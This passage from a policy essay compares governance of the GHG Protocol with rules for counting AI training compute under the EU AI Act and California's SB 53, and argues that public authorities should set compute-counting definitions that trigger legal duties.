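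A regulator could instead begin with complete records from newly built clusters, where the equipment is easier to install, and add older sites later. The early results would support definite conclusions about each covered site, but not about the whole company. Old models could also get extra time, as they do under the EU's AI Act, which gives developers until August 2027 to bring general-purpose models released before August 2025 into compliance. An extension like this makes sense for paperwork, but a permanent exemption would be risky if developers could keep training an old model under the old rules.

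### Who should decide what counts

The GHG Protocol is a private body, but its rules increasingly have legal force. Respondents pointed out that Californian, European and international reporting rules build on them. The GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026), a summary of the board's 14 July meeting, lists observers from five organisations, including the SBTi and the body behind the international accounting standards. These observers help keep the different rules compatible, but the companies and citizens the rules affect cannot vote the board out.

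A dispute over a separate GHG Protocol rule, on counting carbon in forests, has made the question of who controls the rules more urgent. A scientist resigned from the World Resources Institute, which helped to found the GHG Protocol, amid the dispute, according to Accounting Today's *Dispute over counting forest carbon roils global standard-setter* (2026). Aronoff (2026), in *Did the Forestry Industry Just Get to Write Its Own Emissions Rules?*, describes two resignations, accusations of industry capture and allegedly secret working groups. The accusations concern forestry and don't show that anyone captured the electricity revision, whose drafts and consultation results are public.

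In October 2026 a coalition of civil-society organisations published principles for bodies that write reporting rules, including transparent decisions, balanced participation and safeguards against conflicts of interest. The World Resources Institute endorsed them in *STATEMENT* (2026). Balanced participation will be harder to achieve for compute, because only a few companies train the largest models and they employ many of the relevant experts.

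Rules for counting compute can decide whether a law applies. In the earlier distillation example, the student model is below the EU's threshold if only its own training counts, but well above it if the teacher's training counts too. A group of developers could therefore reduce its members' legal duties through a definition that looks technical.

Developers should still have a say, since they know which records exist and which new training methods would make a rule obsolete. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance is useful for this reason. But where a count triggers legal duties, a public authority should make the final decision, publish its reasons and say who advised it. For voluntary figures, such as a safety share, a private standard could be enough if outsiders had a real part in writing it and each company named the version it used.

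The authority would also have to work faster than the GHG Protocol. The Protocol's electricity revision began in 2022 and will take at least five years. A developer whose compute spending tripled every year, the rate estimated for OpenAI, would be spending about 240 times as much after five years. The AI Act allows the Commission to change the threshold without new legislation, and California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027. Frequent changes would make it harder to compare old models with new ones, so developers should keep the records needed to recalculate earlier totals under the new rule.
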